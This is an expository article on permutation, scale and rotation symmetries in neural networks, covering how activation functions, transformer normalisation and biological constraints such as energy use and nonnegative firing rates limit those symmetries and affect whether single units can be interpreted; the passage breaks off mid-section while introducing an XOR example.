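# Permutation, rotation and scale symmetries in neural networks, and how constraints break them to yield interpretable units

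## Why might the response of a single unit mean nothing?

A symmetry of a neural network is a change to its parameters that leaves its output the same for every input. In many networks, one can reorder the units of a layer together with their connections (permutation symmetry), or multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number (scale symmetry). In some networks, one can also rotate a layer's activity and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate (rotation symmetry). If many internal arrangements produce the same outputs, then recording a single unit in a brain or an artificial network may reveal the arrangement that this particular network ended up with, but little about what the network computes. However, energy is limited, neurons cannot fire at negative rates, and long connections take up space. Each of these constraints rules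 out some of the arrangements.

A *unit* here is one element of an artificial network or one biological neuron. Its *activity* is a single number; for a neuron, this is usually the firing rate, the number of electrical pulses (spikes) it emits per second. Each connection from one unit to another has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly the first unit drives or suppresses the second. Artificial networks usually arrange their units in *layers*: input units that receive the data, output units that hold the result, and hidden units in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares input units to sensory neurons, output units to motor neurons, and hidden units to all other neurons. A hidden unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight of its connection and adds up the products. A linear unit outputs this sum unchanged. A *ReLU* (rectified linear unit) outputs the sum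 if it is positive and zero otherwise, so its activity, like a firing rate, is never negative.

For any one input, the activities of a layer's units form a list of numbers called the layer's *activity vector*. This vector is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, so a layer of two units gives a point on a plane. A *tuning curve* instead follows one unit across many inputs and plots its activity against some property of the input. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) recounts the classic example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the primary visual cortex of the cat. Many neurons there fire most for an edge at one orientation and less and less as the edge turns away from it, which gives a bell-shaped curve.

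A network can be described by its input-output function, by the algorithm that computes that function, or by the implementation, which includes the weights, activity vectors and tuning curves. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) defines an algorithm as a set of steps that solve a problem by manipulating data in a particular format; neurons and synapses implement those steps. Two networks can compute the same function, and even use the same algorithm, while almost everything an electrode would record differs between them.

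### Two units, two variables

A network with two linear hidden units is enough to show the problem. It receives an image of a spot of light and must report the spot's size $s$ and brightness $b$ as numbers. In the first version of the network, unit 1 has activity $s$, unit 2 has activity $b$, and the *readout* (the weights from the hidden layer to the output) copies both numbers. An investigator who records unit 1 while varying the spot finds that the unit's activity increases linearly with size and doesn't change with brightness. She labels it a "size unit", which is correct for this network.

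Now rotate the activity vector by 45 degrees. The new activities are

$$h_1' = \frac{s-b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2' = \frac{s+b}{\sqrt{2}},$$

which takes nothing more than a different set of incoming weights. A different readout undoes the rotation:

$$s = \frac{h_1'+h_2'}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{h_2'-h_1'}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The second network gives exactly the same reports as the first for every possible spot. Here are three of them.

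| Spot | Size, brightness | Units 1 and 2, first network | Units 1 and 2, second network | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1.41, 2.83 | 3, 1 |
| B | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | −1.41, 2.83 | 1, 3 |
| C | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 2.83 | 2, 2 |

Both tuning curves have changed. Unit 1's activity now rises with size, falls with brightness, and is zero whenever the two are equal. Unit 2's activity rises with both. If the investigator tested only these three spots, she would see the same response from unit 2 every time and might well conclude that its activity does not depend on the stimulus, even though the network could not output either variable without it.

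Unit 1 of the second network is informative about the spot, because it perfectly tracks the difference between size and brightness. But it would be wrong to infer that the network works by comparing the two. The network outputs two numbers, and the comparison is a by-product of the axes along which its activity happens to lie. If training rewards only correct outputs, it doesn't favour the first network over the second, or over any other network that a different rotation would produce.

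One thing does survive the rotation. Take the activity vectors for two spots, multiply them unit by unit and add the products; this is their dot product, which is large when the two patterns are strong and alike. The table of dot products for every pair of inputs is the *similarity matrix*. For spots A and B in the first network the entry is 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6. In the second it is 1.41 × (−1.41) + 2.83 × 2.83, which is −2 + 8, again 6. The other entries agree too, so a single matrix serves for both networks:

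| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, collect the hidden activity vectors as the columns of a matrix $H$ and define the similarity matrix as $H^TH$. Applying a rotation $R$ to the activity leaves this matrix unchanged, because $R^TR$ is the identity and so $(RH)^T(RH) = H^TR^TRH = H^TH$. The output is unchanged for the same reason. If $W_1$ holds the incoming weights and $W_2$ the readout weights, the rotated network maps an input $x$ to $W_2R^TRW_1x$, which equals $W_2W_1x$.

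Rotating the hidden activity leaves the similarity matrix unchanged, but stretching the activity changes the matrix. Braun and colleagues point out that a linear network keeps its function under any invertible change $Q$ of its hidden activity, as long as the readout applies $Q^{-1}$. For example, doubling unit 1 in the first network and halving its outgoing weight preserves the function but changes the entry for spot A with itself from 10 to 37. Two networks with the same function may therefore differ in which inputs they represent as similar, so comparing similarity matrices instead of single units does not by itself solve the problem.

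Rotation changes the shape of some tuning curves more than others. If two neurons encode the orientation of an edge with sinusoidal tuning curves a quarter-cycle apart, their activity vector moves around a circle as the edge turns. Rotating that circle changes the orientation each neuron prefers but not the shape of its curve. In general, however, the new curves are weighted sums of the old ones and look nothing like them, as Kriegeskorte and Wei show with a larger population of bell-shaped curves. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) concludes that recorded neurons may bear little relationship to the function an experimenter wants to explain.

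Kriegeskorte and Wei also specify what an investigator loses by keeping only the geometry, meaning the distances between activity patterns, which rotation preserves too. If the noise in the activity has the same size in every direction and does not depend on the stimulus, the geometry determines how well a decoder could tell any two stimuli apart. But it doesn't show whether a few selective neurons carry the information or many neurons share it. Spiking neurons often violate the noise condition because their variability grows with their firing rate, and a correction can even this out only approximately. A rotated code in a brain might therefore not be quite as good as the original.

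### Reading neurons and reading populations

For much of the twentieth century, neurophysiologists had good reason not to worry about any of this, because recording single neurons worked. The "neuron doctrine" held that the single neuron is both the structural and functional unit of the nervous system, and physiologists tried to find the feature of the world that drives each cell. This search succeeded in the early visual cortex, where Hubel and Wiesel found tuned cells arranged in orderly columns. In 1972 Horace Barlow gave the tradition its best-known statement, a neuron doctrine for perception. He proposed that perception corresponds to the activity of a fairly small number of highly selective neurons, each of which stands for a pattern of events about as complex as those that a word names.

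*New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* explains that this approach assumes a population of neurons divides into groups of specialists, one for each variable. Recordings from motor cortex did not fit that assumption. The same neurons tracked both high-level features of a movement, such as its path and speed, and low-level ones, such as muscle force and joint torque, and the correlation between a cell's activity and the movement could drift over time. These results suggested that the question "what does this neuron stand for?" sometimes has no good answer. They do not show that the axes of motor cortex are arbitrary, since a brain might have good reasons to mix variables in one cell.

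The other tradition starts from the whole pattern of activity. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), its classic statement for artificial networks, contrasts two schemes. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit, and the network's wiring mirrors the structure of the knowledge it contains. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. The paper argues for distributed representations because they are efficient and help networks generalize. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the weights from every unit active in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of those units, so the network automatically generalizes the fact, in part, to gorillas. With one unit per animal, it would need a further mechanism to do this.

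A distributed representation is easy to confuse with an arbitrary rotation, but its units can still have meanings of their own. Hinton and colleagues treated each active unit as standing for a "microfeature" of the item, a finer meaning than "chimpanzee". They also expected the brain to divide into specialized modules, with distributed patterns inside each. The rotation argument goes further, implying that a list of microfeatures, however fine, may be one of infinitely many equally good lists. Proponents of the strong population view accept this and locate computation in the space of activity patterns, where a single neuron matters only for what it contributes to the whole.

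*Representational drift in a code model* (2026) gives the population view some support. It tracked which neurons carried particular programming constructs as a model continued training on computer code. Of the neurons that carried a construct after 84 billion tokens (fragments of text), only 14% still belonged to the group that carried it at the end. Removing the old group at that point did not do significantly more harm than removing random neurons. Yet a linear probe, a weighted sum of activities fitted to the data, could identify the constructs with a median accuracy of at least 0.998 at each of the three trained checkpoints where the study applied it. A catalogue of neurons made early in training would therefore have been mostly out of date by the end, even though the constructs could still be identified from the network's activity. This was not a free rotation, however, because the weights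 kept changing, and it still mattered at a given moment which neurons one picked, since removing the current carriers hurt the model more than removing the former ones.

Most neuroscientists now use both approaches. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) opens its review of population methods with single-unit coding, which it describes as essential for interpreting what neurons select for. It adds that a population can keep two kinds of information separate, so that each can be read out on its own, even when its neurons mix the two in continuously varying ways and form no distinct classes. The second network above fits this description, since size and brightness are perfectly separable there but neither has a unit to itself.

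### A proposal for rescuing the single unit

Whittington and Dorrell agree that rotating, rescaling or reordering neurons can leave the algorithm unchanged while changing how each neuron behaves. But they argue that biological constraints break each of these symmetries in the brain. Spikes and strong synapses use energy, which breaks scale symmetry. Firing rates cannot be negative, which breaks rotation symmetry. Neurons differ in their location, wiring needs and genetic type, which breaks permutation symmetry. With these symmetries broken, a neuron's tuning should reflect the algorithm closely enough to help researchers identify it.

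The spot network shows why rotation needs a constraint of its own. Suppose we measure energy use as the sum of squared activities. The diagonal of the similarity matrix gives this sum for each spot (10, 10 and 8). Rotation doesn't change the matrix, so both networks use 28 in total, and a constraint on this kind of energy can't distinguish them. (Whittington and Dorrell note that some other energy measures can, so pairing each constraint with one symmetry is a slight simplification.) Nonnegativity does distinguish them, because spot B requires an activity of −1.41 from unit 1 of the second network. A ReLU would set that activity to zero, giving the hidden layer the same pattern as for spot C, and the network would output size 2 and brightness 2 for both. Adding a constant boost to unit 1 would fix this, but the boost would itself use energy. Swapping the two units of the first network violates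 neither constraint. It also doesn't make the tuning curves harder to interpret, since there is still a size unit and a brightness unit, just in different positions.

On this view, most biological details do not limit which algorithm the brain can use. Whittington and Dorrell distinguish details that constrain the algorithm from those that only help implement it. In a computer, for example, the chemical treatment of the silicon is vital but does not restrict which programs can run, whereas finite memory does. They guess, with some reluctance, that ion channels, dendrites and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) mostly help implement the algorithm without constraining it.

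The first claim of the thesis is that the constraints fix the responses of individual units, so that a second brain or network with the same task and limits would arrive at the same tuning curves. The second is that these responses line up with the variables the algorithm uses. The first could be true without the second, because a constraint might force every unit into one particular response that is still a mixture of those variables. The units would then be reliable but hard to read. Whittington and Dorrell call the thesis "a long way from substantiated". Most of their argument concerns the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, where theorists have fairly definite ideas about the task. In vision, the algorithm is unknown and often the task is too, which leaves little to check a neuron's tuning against.

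## Which changes leave a network's function untouched?

Rotation cost the spot network nothing because its hidden units were linear. Most networks use nonlinear units, and the kind of nonlinearity determines which symmetries remain. One hidden layer of $n$ units is enough to derive them. For an input $x$, such a network computes

$$f(x) = d + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

Here $w_i$ and $a_i$ are the incoming and outgoing weights of unit $i$, the constants $b_i$ and $d$ are *biases*, and the *activation function* $\sigma$ turns a unit's summed input into its activity. In matrix notation, the $w_i$ are the rows of $W_1$ and the $a_i$ are the columns of $W_2$.

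### Reordering, flipping, rescaling and mixing

The output is a sum over units, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Two units with the same activation function can therefore swap places, along with their weights and biases, without changing the output. A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ orderings, or 3,628,800 for ten units.

Some networks can also flip the sign of a unit. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, is odd, meaning that $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. Reversing the sign of a unit's incoming weights and bias reverses its activity, and reversing its outgoing weights cancels the effect:

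$$(-a_i)\tanh(-w_i \cdot x - b_i) = a_i\tanh(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

Each of the $n$ units can flip sign independently, which gives $2^n$ combinations. In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) multiply this by the number of orderings and get 3.7 billion equivalent sets of weights for ten tanh units. They add that the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, has nearly the same symmetry. Since $\sigma(z) = 1 - \sigma(-z)$, a flip leaves a constant that the next layer's bias can absorb.

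ReLU units can be rescaled without changing the network's function. For any positive number $c$, $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$, so a unit can multiply its incoming weights and bias by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$. A negative $c$ doesn't work, because the unit would then switch on for negative sums instead of positive ones, so ReLU units cannot flip sign in the way described above. Since $c$ can take any positive value, the equivalent networks form a continuous family. Dong and Cheng (2026) show in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* that each active unit contributes one direction in which the weights can move during learning without affecting the function.

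Linear units have by far the most freedom. As in the spot network, any invertible matrix $Q$ can mix them if the readout undoes it, so $W_1$ becomes $QW_1$ and $W_2$ becomes $W_2Q^{-1}$ (the biases $b$ become $Qb$). For ten units, $Q$ has 100 free entries. Rotations are the special case $Q^{-1} = Q^T$ and account for 45 of these 100 dimensions. Factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors, has the same problem, because the analyst can rotate the factors without changing the fit. The online notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) draws this parallel and suggests that, if nonlinear networks have a rotation problem too, a unit that responds to one particular face is just "luck-of-the-draw", since an equivalent network would have no such unit.

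### Why an elementwise nonlinearity blocks rotation

Rotation and ReLU usually do not commute, meaning that the result depends on which is applied first. Suppose two ReLU units receive the sums $z = (1, -1)$, and apply the 45-degree rotation from the spot network. Rotating $z$ first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which then rotates to (0.71, 0.71).

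No other readout can compensate, as the sums $z = (0, -1)$ show. ReLU turns them into (0, 0). Rotating them first gives (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0). No matrix can map (0, 0) to (0.71, 0), because every matrix maps zero to zero.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, made this test general. For a given activation function they collect every invertible matrix $A$ that has a partner $B$ with

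$$\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for all } z.$$

Let $A$ and $B$ be invertible matrices such that $\sigma(Az) = B\sigma(z)$ for every input $z$ to the activation function $\sigma$. Applying $A$ to a layer's incoming weights and biases and $B^{-1}$ to its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. The matrices $A$ for which such a $B$ exists form the *intertwiner group* of $\sigma$.

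For ReLU, the group contains only permutations combined with positive scalings. To see why, differentiate the condition with respect to $z_j$:

$$\sigma'\big((Az)_i\big)\,A_{ij} = B_{ij}\,\sigma'(z_j).$$

The slope $\sigma'$ of a ReLU is 0 for negative sums and 1 for positive ones. Suppose row $i$ of $A$ had two nonzero entries, $A_{ij}$ and $A_{ik}$. If we hold $z_j$ at some positive value and vary $z_k$, the right-hand side stays constant, but a large enough change in $z_k$ changes the sign of $(Az)_i$, which makes the left-hand side jump between 0 and $A_{ij}$. This is a contradiction, so no row has two nonzero entries. Since $A$ is invertible, each row and each column must then have exactly one, so $A$ can only reorder the units and multiply each by a number, which must be positive for ReLU.

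Nearly the same proof covers any activation function that is neither constant nor linear and has a slope at all but finitely many points, but the permitted multipliers depend on the function. The table gives the results of Godfrey and colleagues, except for the tanh entry, which comes from a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*.

| Activation function | Permitted change to the incoming side, besides reordering | Matching change to the outgoing weights |
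|---|---|---|
| Linear | Any invertible matrix $Q$ | Multiply by $Q^{-1}$ |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Multiply a unit by $c > 0$ | Divide by $c$ |
| tanh | Flip a unit's sign | Flip the sign |
| Gaussian bump | Flip a unit's sign | None |
| Power $z^d$ | Multiply a unit by any nonzero $c$ | Divide by $c^d$ |
| GELU | None | None |

Leaky ReLU has a smaller slope for negative sums than for positive ones. GELU is a smoothed ReLU that looks almost identical on a plot, but the difference near zero removes exact scale symmetry.

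These activation functions prevent rotation symmetry because they act on one unit at a time. Zhao and colleagues describe *radial* networks, whose activation function multiplies a layer's whole activity vector by a factor that depends only on the vector's length. Rotation doesn't change that length, so rotating the vector before applying the activation function gives the same result as rotating it afterward.

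Godfrey and colleagues also checked the ReLU result on a trained five-layer image classifier. They transformed the sums entering one ReLU layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The network lost much less accuracy after a random permutation with positive scaling than after a random rotation, as the theory predicts.

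But exact symmetry does not account for all the differences between separately trained networks. Another experiment joined the early layers of one classifier to the late layers of a second, trained from different starting weights. When the connecting layer could only reorder and rescale channels (the sets of units that apply one filter across the image), the loss in accuracy stayed below about 10% at all but one of the layers. With an unrestricted linear connection and a bias, there was almost no loss. The two classifiers were therefore not reordered copies of each other, which is unsurprising because networks can reach similar accuracy without computing the same function.

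### When the function determines the weights

These derivations show that certain changes preserve a network's function, but not that they are the only ones that do. The intertwiner argument covers only matrices that act on a whole layer, and two networks might compute the same function without being related by such matrices. Around 1990, Robert Hecht-Nielsen asked whether any two tanh networks that compute the same function must be related by some combination of reordering and sign flips.

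Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if a tanh network with one hidden layer is *irreducible*, the only weight changes that preserve its function are reordering the hidden units and flipping the sign of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) lists the conditions for irreducibility. No unit may have incoming weights that are all zero or outgoing weights that are all zero, and no two units may have identical, or exactly opposite, incoming weights and biases. If a network breaks one of these conditions, a smaller network could compute the same function, and many more weight settings give that function than reordering and sign flips can produce. Almost all possible weight settings are irreducible, but Farrugia-Roberts warns that training does not pick weights at random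 and might favour settings with redundant units.

*On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* (Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen, 1993) shows that, for tanh networks of any depth, reordering and sign flips generate every analytic rule that can be applied to all weight settings without changing any network's function. An analytic rule is one smooth enough to equal its own power series. Without this condition, there could be other rules that change only the weights of redundant networks. The paper also shows that the copies of an optimal set of weights all lie on one sphere in weight space, because neither operation changes the size of any weight. A penalty on the sum of squared weights is therefore the same for every copy.

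*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) extended uniqueness to tanh networks with many layers. Fefferman and Markel treat the input as a complex number. A tanh unit in the first layer then becomes infinite at evenly spaced points in the complex plane, and the position and spacing of these points give its bias and weight, up to sign. The infinities of units in each later layer accumulate around those of the layer before. One can work out the number of layers from this nested pattern, then the number of units in each, then their weights. The proof requires nonzero weights and biases, biases of different sizes within each layer, and ratios between weights that avoid certain fractions. *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks* (Kurková and Kainen, 1994) covers a much wider range of activation functions, but only for networks with a single hidden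 layer.

The symmetries of ReLU networks are harder to characterize. Phuong and Lampert showed in *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks* (2020) that if the layers never get wider from input to output, permutation and positive scaling are the only transformations of the weights that preserve the function. Zhao and colleagues describe this result as holding for a set of weights of positive measure, so weights outside that set may have other symmetries.

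*A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a neat example of the extra freedom. These two networks have three hidden units each and compute the same function of $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2) + \text{ReLU}(-x_1-1) + \text{ReLU}(-x_2-1) - 6,$$

$$\text{ReLU}(2-x_1-x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1+1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2+1) - 10.$$

The two networks compute the same function because $\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(-z) = z$. This identity reduces the difference between the two sets of hidden units to $(x_1+x_2-2) - (x_1+1) - (x_2+1) = -4$, and the output biases make up for the 4. At the input (0, 0), all three hidden units of the first network are silent, while those of the second are active at 2, 1 and 1, yet both networks output −6. The units in the two networks have opposite responses, and no reordering or positive scaling turns one set into the other. This equivalence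 holds only because the incoming weights of the first network, (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), happen to add up to exactly zero, so a slight change to one of them would break it.

*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that typical weights in networks with one hidden layer are unique up to permutation and scaling, but that no general description was known for networks with more hidden layers. Experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite suggest that symmetries beyond these two become less likely in wider networks and more likely in deeper ones.

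Uniqueness also has practical consequences. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) reviews methods that reconstruct the weights of an unknown ReLU network, up to permutation and positive scaling, by sending it inputs and observing the outputs. These methods search for the kinks in the network's function that occur where a ReLU unit switches on or off. Reordering or rescaling units leaves the kinks in place, but rotating the incoming weights would generally move them.

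So in a network without redundant units, an elementwise nonlinearity can make each unit's response largely predictable from the network's function, even without an energy penalty. However, the theorems assume that two networks agree on every possible input, and a task involves only some of them. Zhao and colleagues define weaker, data-dependent symmetries for such tasks. In the extreme case of a single input, almost any invertible change to the incoming weights can be offset by new outgoing weights that reproduce the single output. Also, as noted earlier, a unique response can still be a mixture of variables.

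### The symmetries of a transformer

The transformer, the architecture of today's large language models, combines several of these cases. It splits text into tokens and keeps a vector for each. Researchers call this vector the *residual stream* because every block adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. Attention blocks move information between tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks each contain one hidden layer and process every token separately.

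No elementwise nonlinearity acts on the residual stream. Blocks read from it through some weight matrices and write to it through others. Rotating the stream by $Q$ means replacing each writing matrix $W$, including the token embeddings, with $QW$, and each reading matrix $W$ with $WQ^T$. *ARO* (2026) emphasises that the embeddings, all the layers and the final output matrix must share the same rotation because they all use the same stream.

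The only possible trouble comes from the normalisation step that standardises the size of the vector before a block reads it. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. This depends only on its length, so RMSNorm behaves like the radial nonlinearity above, and $N(Qh) = QN(h)$. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) completes the derivation: a block now receives

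$$WQ^T N(Qh) = WQ^TQN(h) = WN(h),$$

exactly what it received before. The nonlinearity inside an MLP block never comes into contact with $Q$, because $Q$ has already cancelled.

Trained models usually follow the division with learned *gains*, one multiplier per coordinate, which can break the rotation symmetry because they single out the coordinate axes. If the normalisation comes before the block, the next reading matrix can absorb the gains, and rotation again leaves the function unchanged. In models that normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream, the gains sit between the writing matrix and the stream. The *Categorical Atlas* shows that rotation then changes the function.

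The other complication is LayerNorm, an older form of normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates before it divides. Subtracting the mean from the vector (3, 1) gives (1, −1), which has length 1.41. Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 2.83), and subtracting the mean then leaves (−0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. The lengths differ because the subtraction removes the vector's component along (1, 1), and the rotation changes that component. In general, $Q$ commutes with LayerNorm only if it maps the all-ones vector to itself or to its negative. $Q$ can still rotate all the remaining dimensions. Moving the subtraction into the writing matrices turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm and restores full freedom of rotation.

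Attention has internal symmetries of its own. Each attention block contains several *heads*, and in each head every token produces a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much of the other token's value it receives. For any invertible matrix $\Lambda$,

$$(\Lambda q)\cdot(\Lambda^{-T}k) = q^T\Lambda^T\Lambda^{-T}k = q \cdot k,$$

so a head can mix the coordinates of its queries in any invertible way if it changes its keys to match. A similar freedom exists between values and outputs. The head takes a weighted average of the value vectors and multiplies it by an output matrix, with nothing nonlinear in between, so an invertible map applied to the values cancels against its inverse in the output matrix. Whole heads can also trade places.

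Rotary position codes restrict the first of these freedoms. Many models use them to encode how far apart two tokens are. The codes group the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives the remaining freedom. A permitted $\Lambda$ has to commute with these rotations at every distance between tokens. If each pair of coordinates is treated as one complex number, each rotation becomes multiplication by a complex number of size 1. Since the speeds differ, $\Lambda$ can only rotate and rescale each pair separately, which takes two numbers per pair. For a head with 64 coordinates, the freedom shrinks from 4,096 dimensions to 64. According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), the symmetry between values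 and outputs is unaffected, because the position codes are not applied to the values.

The hidden layer of an MLP block applies an elementwise nonlinearity, and with GELU units, the only intertwiner symmetry is reordering the units. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, wrote a program that derives a network's permutation symmetries from its code. For GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, it found 301 groups of coordinates, each of which can be reordered independently of the others. One group consists of the residual stream's 768 coordinates. Each of the 12 transformer layers adds two groups for each of its 12 attention heads and one group of 3,072 MLP units.

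### Rotating real language models

Engineers now routinely rotate trained models into more convenient coordinate systems. *SliceGPT* (2024) proved that rotating a transformer's weights and the activity between its blocks leaves the output unchanged, and used this *computational invariance* to compress language models. It rotates the residual stream and then deletes rows and columns of the weight matrices. Only the deletion introduces approximation error. SliceGPT uses a different rotation for each block, which requires an extra matrix multiplication on the residual stream between blocks, so the rotated model's architecture differs slightly from the original. Using the same rotation for all blocks avoids this.

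*QuaRot* (2024) used rotation for *quantisation*, which saves memory and computation by storing numbers with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 levels. If one coordinate of a vector is 8 and the rest are below 0.5, levels that reach as far as 8 are about one unit apart, and the small values round to zero. A suitable rotation can spread the large value across coordinates, turning (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length but half the range. QuaRot moves the gains of RMSNorm into the neighbouring weights before rotating, so any loss of quality comes from the rounding.

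Later methods choose the rotation more carefully or apply it to other models. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) searches for rotations that make the weights easier to compress. *GLF-Q* (2026) rotates vision transformers, which process patches of an image, and undoes the rotation in the final classification layer. *GaugeQuant* (2026) learns rotations suited to quantisation and uses the freedom between values and outputs, but leaves out the queries and keys because rotary position codes leave too few parameters there to help. It also considers rotating the activity of the MLP units. The next matrix can undo this rotation, but the weights before the nonlinearity can't absorb it, so the model would have to compute it as an extra step. *TopK-Guided* (2026), which skips less important activities to save computation, applies the rotation once, before the model is used. Apart from rounding error, the rotated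 model gives the same outputs as the original with the same number of arithmetic operations.

Such a rotation can greatly change the tuning curve of a coordinate in a language model's residual stream, but it leaves the tuning curve of an MLP unit exactly the same because the rotation cancels before the unit receives its input. The network's function does not distinguish the axes of the residual stream, although training may still have favoured some of them.

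## How far can internal activity vary, and what does an energy budget settle?

In linear networks with one hidden layer, the hidden activity can look like almost anything while the output stays the same. Knowing a network's symmetries does not by itself show how much its activity can vary in this way. Braun and colleagues derived every set of weights that minimises the training error of such a linear network, then asked which further requirements would tie the hidden activity to the task.

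### All the optimal linear networks

Most of this freedom appears even in a tiny network with two inputs, one linear hidden unit and one output. The incoming weights are $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the outgoing weight is $a$. The only training example has input (1, 0) and target 1. The error is zero whenever $aw_1 = 1$, so $w_1$ can be 100 if $a$ is 0.01. The weight $w_2$ can take any value, because the second input is zero throughout training.

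Braun and colleagues solved the general case, for any training data and any hidden layer at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers. Hidden units may respond to aspects of the input unrelated to the targets, as long as the readout cancels the effect on the output. They may also respond in any way to inputs that never occur. The set of all these *general solutions* contains three regions where the weights also minimise some measure of size. In the table, $X$ holds the training inputs as columns, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

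| Region | What the weights also minimise | Miniature network | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | $aw_1 = 1$, any $w_2$ | Almost free |
| Least-squares | $\|W_2W_1\|^2$ | $aw_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 0$ | Almost free |
| Minimum representation norm | $\|W_1X\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2$ | $a = w_1 = \pm 1$, any $w_2$ | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | $\|W_1\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2$ | $a = w_1 = \pm 1$, $w_2 = 0$ | Unique |

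Braun and colleagues showed how little the general and least-squares solutions constrain activity, using a task with 16 items, each presented to the network as a random list of 16 numbers. The network had to report where each item belonged in a hierarchy of 31 categories. A pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable. The activity of 16 hidden units for 16 items forms a 16 × 16 grid of numbers, and they found optimal weights for which this grid, plotted as an image, is a picture of an elephant. The readout still extracts the correct categories from this activity, but the structure in its similarity matrix comes from the elephant rather than the hierarchy.

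In the minimum-representation-norm region, items closer together in the hierarchy have more similar activity. In the minimum-weight-norm region, the similarity of activity depends on both the hierarchy and the similarity of the inputs. The two regions coincide if the inputs are *whitened*, meaning uncorrelated and equally variable. In both regions, the activity of individual units looks arbitrary because any rotation of the hidden layer gives another solution in the same region.

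This complicates comparing networks by their activity. Braun and colleagues moved networks at random through a region and found that a linear decoder fitted to the initial hidden activity soon failed, even though the network's own output never changed. Recorded activity can therefore drift without any change in function. They also used linear regression to predict one network's activity from another's. The accuracy of these predictions depended mainly on which regions the two networks came from, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function. Activity from least-squares networks gave the best predictions because it also carries information that the task doesn't need.

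### Redundant and cancelling units

Hidden activity in ReLU networks can also vary widely, even though it cannot be rotated. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until the activity for 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the label that the network assigned to any training image. Keeping the labels fixed therefore leaves the hidden activity a lot of freedom, though the network's exact outputs could change.

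Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, impose the stricter condition that the output must stay the same for every possible input. They study networks with one nonlinear hidden layer, and call the list of a unit's activities across the tested inputs a *feature*. If $v_j$ is the feature of unit $j$, written as a column, the similarity matrix is a sum with one term per unit:

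$$H^TH = \sum_j v_jv_j^T.$$

Apart from reordering, which does not affect this sum, every symmetry they consider acts on the activity through three operations or their inverses:

- *Adding* a feature. A new unit with an outgoing weight of zero can respond to anything without affecting the output. So can a group of units with the same incoming weights, if their outgoing weights cancel, such as 5 and −5.
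- *Duplicating* a feature. Two copies of a unit, each with half of the original outgoing weight, have the same effect on the output as one, but contribute twice as much to the similarity matrix.
- *Scaling* a feature. Tripling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and dividing its outgoing weights by three multiplies its contribution to the matrix by nine.

Their running example is the XOR ("exclusive or") task. The input is a pair of numbers, each −1 or 1, and the network must detect whether their signs differ. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with two hidden ReLU units, and 296 reached almost zero error. These fell into six types, which form two families. In one family the output depends only on the difference between the inputs, and in the other only on their sum. Here is one type from each family, rescaled to give round numbers, with $d = (x_2-x_1)/2$ and $s = (x_1+x_2)/2$:

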